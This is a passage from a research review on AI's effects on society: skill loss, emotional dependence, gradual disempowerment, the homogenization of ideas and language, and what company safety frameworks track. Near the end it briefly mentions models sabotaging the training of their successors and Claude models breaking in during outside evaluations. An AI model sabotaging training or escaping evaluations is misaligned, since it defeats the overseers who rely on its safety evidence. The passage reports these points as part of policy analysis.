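Participants in the trial also spent little time with the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. We can learn little from these results about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every evening over a year. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for well-being.

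### Learning to program with an assistant

Skill is easier to test than emotional dependence because researchers can take the AI away and test people without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study run through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

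The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15% than to the 17% they report. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to about seven. The measured gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes and had to fix them. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI.

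People with the AI assistant were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
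|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

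The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. If the pattern holds up, usage analysis could use it. Someone who only pastes in finished code looks nearly the same at first as someone who pastes it in and then asks how it works, but the follow-up questions appear in the transcript. Because the transcript doesn't include quiz scores, developers would need a study like this one to know what to look for.

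This trial measured whether people learned something new during a single hour and gave them the quiz right afterward. It did not test whether programmers lose skills they already have. The participants did not need Trio for their jobs, and they used a chat window, whereas many programmers now leave the work to agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more.

Researchers had trouble keeping people from using AI for even an hour. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers switched to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check compliance. This problem would be much worse in a trial lasting a year.

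### Worse alone, or just less practised

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger trials, with 1,222 people in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where they could simply ask it for the answers. Others solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, while the others solved 74%. The AI users also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%), although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

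Skipping is a useful measure because it reflects willingness to try, the part of dependence that an exam score can miss. But the first experiment exaggerated the gap between the groups. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Overall, exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which made the group without AI look more skilled than it was.

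The researchers fixed this in a second experiment by selecting people based on a test taken before anyone had access to the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (10% against 7%). After this correction, there was still evidence that AI reduced performance, but much weaker evidence that it made people give up. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also performed worse after losing access to the AI.

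In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had scored similarly beforehand, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, and Liu and colleagues caution that the difference may not be causal.

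These results may reflect a lack of practice rather than dependence. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen fractions, and many of the others had not. Someone who watched television for 15 minutes would also do worse than someone who practised, without having become dependent on television. The experiments show that copying answers is a poor substitute for practice, but they don't show whether the deficit lasts until the next day or grows with a year of use.

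A larger trial in schools, reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), found a similar result over a longer period. In the trial, by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Another version of the tutor, which used the same model with different instructions and limits on what it would reveal, did less harm.

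### Doctors who had used AI

All these trials studied people who were learning or practising. Evidence that experienced professionals lose an established skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterward.

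A difference this large would seldom arise by chance. But the study didn't compare these centres with any that never adopted AI, so other causes are possible. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call the evidence correlational. If the tool did cause the fall, it could have serious consequences, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer that the doctor could have prevented.

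A separate worry is that trainees who rely on AI from the start will never develop the skill they are training for, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) calls "never-skilling." Comparing scores from before and after people start using AI would not detect this, because these trainees have no earlier skill to lose. Researchers would have to compare them with trainees who learned without AI.

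### Results that point the other way

Some people learn more with AI. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor, which made them complete the reasoning themselves, learned more in less time than classmates in an active-learning lesson. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A gain of that size typically moves an average person above about 84% of an untrained group.

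These findings fit quite well with the findings of harm. People learned less when the AI did the task for them and more when it made them do the task themselves. "AI use" is therefore too broad a category for measuring dependence, in trials or usage records. Developers can also act on this difference, since the two mathematics tutors ran on the same model.

A person's finished work may not show whether they are learning from AI or have stopped practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any ban on AI, and both kinds of programmer can submit equally good solutions there.

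The study examined a practice pattern that may be a sign of AI use. Among most users, this pattern went with slower growth in skill, but not among those linked to teams for the main international student contests, which prohibit AI. Among newer competitors who reached the university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern even went with better results without AI. The study suggests that qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI as a substitute for practice. If so, researchers who looked only at elite competitors would get far too positive a view of how AI use relates to skill.

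### From dependent people to a disempowered society

A society could become dependent on AI in a larger sense. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its own institutions without any AI seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment. The argument has six premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
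2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, institutions will need people less and people will have less influence over them.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area will cause losses in others. For example, companies can use economic power to change the law, and the new law can give them more economic power.
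6. If this continues, people will eventually be unable to regain control, and perhaps unable even to provide for themselves.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if its leaders don't care about them. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken. Citizens could still vote, but they would have lost the leverage they had when the government needed their taxes.

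Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that this could leave most citizens with less power, but doubts that everyone would lose it. As long as AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see how the people who run governments and AI companies would lose control too. Power would then be concentrated among a few people, which would be bad but is a different danger, and the sixth premise would be false.

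Competition is a possible answer. A chief executive who insists on understanding every decision may lose to a rival who lets AI decide faster. Each might prefer that both slow down, but whoever slowed down alone would risk losing. They would then keep their titles but gradually lose their influence, much as a king can remain head of state while others govern. The main dispute is probably whether this would happen with well-behaved AI. The history of monarchy doesn't help much to settle it, since many kings gave up power only after a revolution or the threat of one.

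Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, it contains only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology itself does.

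This is a fair criticism of any forecast that the slide will be smooth. It is less damaging to the claim that the slide is possible, because the second premise also suggests why resistance might fail. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. The outcome therefore largely depends on whether people object early, while they still have leverage, and a harm that builds up slowly gives them little reason to.

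Matthew Barnett questions whether the outcome would be bad. In a reply to Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he observes that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison seems most apt if humans would remain safe and prosperous, as many former aristocrats did, but it offers no reassurance if the sixth premise is right and people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

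### What data about individuals can test

Studies of individuals are mostly relevant to the third premise. They can show whether people who use AI let it judge for them, whether they can go back to judging for themselves, and whether their work still reflects what they think. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the people on those teams have largely stopped judging for themselves, a growing amount of important work could express values that none of them hold.

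Researchers could test part of this now by asking officials to write down their position on a planning application, letting half of them draft the decision with AI, and comparing each decision with the official's original position. A large gap in the AI group would support the third premise. Finding no gap would count against one route to disempowerment, but not against the others. For example, a worker whose employer replaces her with an AI agent loses her economic influence even if she has never used a chatbot and her skills are as good as ever.

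The other premises require different evidence. Tax records and employment figures bear on the second, because they can show how much governments and companies still need people's work. Testing the fifth would require comparing many institutions over many years to see whether a loss of influence in one spreads to others. The sixth concerns a point of no return, and no survey of users could show that a society had passed it. Organisations could at least test how easily they can go back to working without AI. A hospital or tax office could switch off its AI for a day, as some already rehearse for power cuts, and see which decisions its staff can still make.

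## Loss of diversity in ideas and writing

A hospital can find out whether its staff depend on AI by switching it off for a day, but even testing every member of staff this way would not detect homogenization, which is a loss of differences between people. *The convergence paradox* warns against confusing individuals with the group, since a whole market can rely on one algorithm while the people in it still feel distinctive. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the quality and novelty of a single idea and the diversity of a set of ideas.

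AI could make people more alike in several ways, and each needs its own evidence. Models may write much the same thing for everyone. People who use them may produce similar work, depending on how much of the models' text they keep. People may also come to hold similar beliefs, but this is harder to show because two people can send identical AI-written letters and privately disagree with different parts of them.

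### Four people's views

Suppose four people give their views on a new tax as 0, 2, 8 and 10, on a scale with no fixed ends. The mean is 5. Variance, a standard measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean:

(25 + 9 + 9 + 25) / 4 = 17

Each person then discusses the tax with a chatbot and shifts their view somewhat.

| | Views | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 2, 8, 10 | 17 |
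| Each moves halfway to the mean | 2.5, 3.5, 6.5, 7.5 | 4.25 |
| Each moves equally far outward | −2.5, 0.5, 9.5, 12.5 | 38.25 |

In both cases, the two people at the ends move by 2.5 points and the two in the middle by 1.5. An analyst who scored each conversation separately for how far it shifted the user would record the same four scores whether the group had drawn together or split apart. Recording the direction of each move would not be enough either. Someone who goes from 2 to 3.5 moves towards the average of the other three people if those three are at 0, 8 and 10, but away from it if they are all at 0.

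A fall in variance can also be good, for instance if people are converging on a correct answer. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups tried to guess a hidden word. Both all-human and human-AI groups guessed less varied words as the game went on, probably because they were closing in on the target. AI-only groups were less varied still. On average, 37% of the words they guessed in a game were unique, compared with 58% for human-AI groups and 86% for people working alone. But the AI-only groups stayed in one small area of vocabulary even though their scores were poor.

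### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on writing with AI. The researchers asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories, without knowing at first which writers had access to AI.

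Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book, by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured the cosine similarity between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group. This score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when two texts have almost nothing in common. It rose by 0.0087 with one idea and 0.0072 with five.

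These changes are small. The scores of stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, and the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) gives the same percentages as increases in the similarity scores themselves, which makes the effect sound far larger than it was.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma: each writer does better by using AI, but readers get a narrower choice of stories. Later studies have mostly found the same loss. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, estimated that AI assistance reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in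 which people had to invent a toy. Only 6% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those from people without it. The review also reports that 52,000 chess players improved with AI feedback but converged on similar opening moves.

Wan and Kalman suspected that Doshi and Hauser's writers had converged because GPT-4 had offered them all similar ideas. They therefore created ten AI personas, such as a technophile from the Caribbean who loves comedy, and had each one write 30 plots. Plots from different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt. Writers who received the more varied plots produced stories about as diverse as those of writers without AI. This result does not rule out a loss as small as the one in the original experiment, but developers could easily try using varied personas.

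### What survives editing

One objection to experiments like these is that people outside a laboratory don't accept whatever a model suggests. They choose, rewrite and ask again, especially when they want to stand out. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this in two trials. In one, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The researchers offered half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality.

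Most people who could use AI asked it for at least one complete draft, but few accepted the draft unchanged. On embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. Editing therefore undid much of the homogenization, but in 19 of 28 tests, the final texts of people with AI were still significantly more alike than those of people without it. The tests used seven embedding models that measure overlapping things, so they provide much less evidence than 28 independent tests would.

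In the camera task, AI users offered a bonus for originality also wrote more varied pitches than AI users paid for quality, on six of the seven measures. They used the assistant about as much but copied less of its text. In the smaller story trial, the difference in variety was not significant. Outside the laboratory, an applicant to a competitive university has a similar reason to be original, but an employee writing a routine report may have none. Participants with more experience of AI also tended to keep more of its text. Jo and Raghavan did not assign experience at random, so something else may explain this, but if habit is the cause, people may edit less as they get used to AI.

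AI's effect on diversity also depends on what people use it for. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. One group worked alone, another received metaphors from an AI, and a third thought of their own metaphors and used AI only to write the short accompanying explanations. The AI's metaphors made the pool less varied. The third group's metaphors were about as varied as those of people working alone, but using AI made their explanations more uniform. When the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, the third group's work was no more varied than the second group's.

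Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. The researchers could no longer detect this advantage among people who received the AI's metaphors, but the gap did not change by a statistically significant amount, so it is too early to conclude that AI cancels out the benefit of mixing native and non-native speakers. They have stronger evidence that AI cannot replace a mixed group. They had three models imitate every participant, using details such as age, education and first language, and every pool of imitations was less diverse than every human pool. The best model reached about 75% of the diversity of people working alone. Raising the models' randomness setting helped only until the text began to break down, and at the highest setting about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish.

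Jo and Raghavan's story trial seems to conflict with the metaphor experiment. Their participants also thought of ideas before they had access to AI, but by the end the differences in wording had disappeared, while the embeddings still showed more similarity. The measure may explain the conflict because, as Jo and Raghavan note, an embedding mixes meaning with style. A high similarity score could mean that two people had the same thought or only that they expressed different thoughts in the same style. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI made style more uniform but left the core content the same, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). If everyone wrote in the same style, society would be duller but could still have as many ideas as before.

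### Different models, similar answers

When a model gives many people similar suggestions, their ideas may converge. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, doubt that using different models would do much to prevent this. They took 100 open-ended requests from the public WildChat conversations and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two models from the Qwen family produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

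Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request would be much more similar than that, because they share a topic, a language and a rough length. For pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

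Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of the pairs in the original study. The models therefore repeat themselves more than the shared request can explain, but by a factor of two or three, which is far less than the first comparison implied. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its random pairs are not a matched baseline.

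Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, compared with 90.2% in the original study's data. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would do so if asked. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used AI.

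*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) partly fills this gap with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt. Stories from ten models were consistently more similar to one another than the human stories were, according to both human judges and automatic methods. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models, because people who post on the forum can read earlier replies and have a reason to try something different, whereas a model starts each story without having seen the others.

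### Rare ideas that AI spreads

A chatbot can also introduce people to ideas that few of them would have had. Whether this makes a population more or less diverse depends on how far it goes. Suppose there are two ways to treat a sore knee, and a fraction *p* of people know only the second while everyone else knows only the first. The chance that two people picked at random know different treatments is

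2*p*(1 − *p*)

If one person in a thousand knows the second treatment and everyone else knows the first, the chance that two randomly chosen people know different treatments is about 0.2%. If a chatbot spreads the second treatment to half the population, the chance rises to 50%. But if the chatbot keeps recommending it until 95% of people know only that treatment, the chance falls to 9.5%. A study of the first year would find that AI increased diversity, but a study of the tenth year might find the opposite, even though the chatbot's advice hadn't changed.

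Models do seem able to produce rare ideas. In the metaphor data, Schaeffer and colleagues found many uncommon comparisons besides the river, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, although most of the rarest came from models that offered several metaphors at once. Changing the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, produced more varied embeddings and made the most common idea less dominant, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that common remedies, such as telling models what to avoid or increasing randomness, did little to make stories more varied. Users can therefore get somewhat less predictable answers by asking for them, but most people will probably never change the request.

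### From similar text to similar beliefs

Evidence about beliefs is scarcer and less consistent. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured people's political attitudes before and after 4,088 conversations with language models. The conversations changed people's views on many topics but did not make those views more alike across the population. Polarization rose slightly, though not significantly more than in a control group (*p* = 0.07), and the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. That gap had narrowed in earlier events where people deliberated with one another. These results cover only a single conversation, so the study could have missed small shifts that add up to convergence over years.

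*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how people's beliefs might slowly converge. A model learns what people believe and repeats it to them. People take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next version of the model then learns from these more confident people, so each person's opinion has counted at least twice.

In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people each make noisy observations of some quantity and consult one AI. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight *λ*₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

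(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

the group is certain not to settle on the truth, however many observations its members make. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. This is less alarming than it looks, because people usually give less weight to a large anonymous pool than to a friend, and the model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from other sources.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents consulted an AI authority about topics from Reddit, and the agents converged on extreme views. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which a neutral model drew groups from extreme towards more balanced opinions. Both studies used language models in place of people, so neither is good evidence about what people would do.

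The third part of the study used real conversations: 837,989 of them from WildChat, by 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted concepts from the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad categories near the root. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest category that contained both. If *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *S* the number in that category, the diversity score is

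*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*S*) / log *T*

The score is 1 if every pair has only the root in common and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair fell within a category of 1,000, the score would be 0.5.

For concepts concerning morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend on the researchers' main measure turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after the switches, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

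The study measured what people wrote to a chatbot, which is only indirectly related to what they believe. A user may stop asking about religion and start asking about tax law without changing their beliefs. The kinds of people and tasks on the site could also have changed. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

### "Delve" in print and in speech

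Changes in vocabulary are much easier to establish than changes in belief. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They estimated how often each word would have appeared in 2024 without language models by projecting the trend from 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. They found 454 unusually frequent words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The words from 2021 were nearly all related to the pandemic, such as "respiratory", while those from 2024 were almost all stylistic, such as "crucial" and "notably".

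From these words, Kobak and colleagues estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024. But the counts cannot show whether a researcher pasted in a model's sentence or picked up its vocabulary. They are also weak evidence of whether the research itself became less varied.

Speech is better evidence that people have absorbed a word, because people can't paste text into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. The study estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that had followed the same path before its release, a technique called synthetic control. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44%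 more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate.

It then fell to about 15% below the estimate, starting around the time OpenAI made a newer model available for free and people began to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common. The researchers confirmed the effect in an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, for example "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

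Together, the podcasts and the experiment are strong evidence that chatbots influence how people talk, but they do not show that people talk more alike. When more people use a rare word, vocabulary at first becomes more varied, as in the example of the two knee treatments. The rise and fall of "delve" also suggests that people may resist some kinds of sameness once they notice them, though they are unlikely to resist the kinds they don't notice.

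### When everyone makes the same mistake

Homogenization does the clearest damage where a society relies on many people judging independently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, there are cases in which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

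In a small invented example, there are three candidates, one excellent and two unsuitable. A firm's own panel ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own panel | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own panel | 44% | 40.5% |
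| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm improves its chance of hiring the excellent candidate by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, down from 44% when they use separate panels. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her. With separate panels, the second firm may still choose her after the first has mistakenly passed her over.

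In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, sharing an algorithm can reduce the quality of decisions even without a sudden shock. This differs from the common comparison to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. The loss may be modest, as it is in the example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Even if the overall loss is small, a candidate whom the shared algorithm wrongly rates poorly may be unable to find work anywhere.

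Firms could restore some independence by buying algorithms from different companies, but only if those algorithms make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the mistakes of more accurate models are more likely to be shared. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

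Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of asking several models and accepting the majority's answer. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 real models. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

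*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large test that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Often far more did, and sometimes all of them. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since test writers deliberately include wrong answers that would tempt people too. Researchers would have to give people and models the same questions to find out whether replacing people with models makes mistakes more alike.

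### How to detect a loss of diversity

To find out whether AI is making university application essays more alike, researchers would need a baseline of essays from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Several years of essays would be better than one, because essays may already have been growing more similar as applicants copied advice from the internet. Archives from that time are valuable because nobody can collect more of them. As the failed pilot on metaphors showed, it is now hard to get people to write without AI, even when they are paid.

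They would also need a comparison group. If average similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.58 at universities that allow AI and from 0.50 to 0.55 at universities that forbid it, the 0.05 increase in the second group would probably have other causes, leaving 0.03 that might be due to AI. This estimate would be too low if applicants ignored the ban, which many participants did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies of programmers. A randomised trial would be more convincing. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run one, since they can assign different versions of a model to different users and follow the results over time. Outsiders could run one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

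The essays then need separate measures for diversity of ideas and diversity of style. Researchers who compare essays in pairs also can't treat each pair as independent evidence, because one unusual essay among 100 affects 99 of the 4,950 pairs. Jo and Raghavan account for this by recalculating their results with one writer left out at a time. Wan and Kalman treated 44,850 comparisons between 300 plots as independent, which greatly overstates how certain they could be that the personas differed.

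Finally, the data should come from several AI companies. Suppose one company serves the two people with views at 0 and 2, and another serves the two at 8 and 10. The first company's chatbot moves both of its users up by 3 points, to 3 and 5, and the second company's moves both of its users down by 3, to 5 and 7. Each company's two users are still 2 points apart, so each company would find its users as diverse as before, but the variance among all four has fallen from 17 to 2.

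The companies could discover this without exchanging transcripts. Each would only have to publish the number of users it had measured, their average view and the variance among them. The variance across all users is the average variance within the companies plus the variance between their averages, both weighted by number of users.

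## What safety frameworks and laws require developers to look for

Neither AI companies' safety frameworks nor the main laws on advanced AI require the companies to publish such figures. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does about them. On paper, the current frameworks and laws cover misaligned models fairly well but mostly leave out harms that build up slowly across many users.

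### What three companies have undertaken

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains the most explicit commitment on misalignment. One of its four capability thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through deliberate or inadvertent sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

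The policy commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all released models, but must cover an unreleased model only if it could pose significantly more risk than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff and by models. The break-ins by Claude models happened in evaluations that an outside partner had built, so a company that did not count such evaluations as "critical" could miss the next break-in too.

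All of this concerns catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. That research includes Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment, but Anthropic's catastrophic-risk thresholds don't require it to repeat the study, or to delay a model if rates of disempowerment rise.

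Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI treats misalignment as something to guard against once a model has dangerous abilities, not as a category of its own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed the prominent coverage of misalignment during internal deployment, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident a company must be that its safeguards work. A company could therefore follow the framework while being only moderately confident in them.

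Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, and expanded its oversight of internal deployments at the same time. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the threshold concerns models whose manipulative abilities "could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours". "Misused" implies that someone intends the manipulation, so the threshold would not obviously cover a chatbot that made all its users slightly more deferential without anyone wanting it to.

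| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Has its own threshold | Requires safeguards, but is not a Tracked Category | Shares a risk domain with automated AI research |
| Internal deployment | Included if a model adds significant risk | Included | Included |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Tracked until April 2025, then dropped | Threshold for misuse |
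| Dependence | No threshold | Not tracked | No threshold |
| Homogenization | No threshold | Not tracked | No threshold |

Companies may still test for the harms whose rows are empty. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, for example, grades replies for encouraging emotional reliance, but a bad result does not trigger any commitment under the framework.

Existing commitments depend largely on the companies' own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises Google's framework for this, finding its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

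### Harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable"

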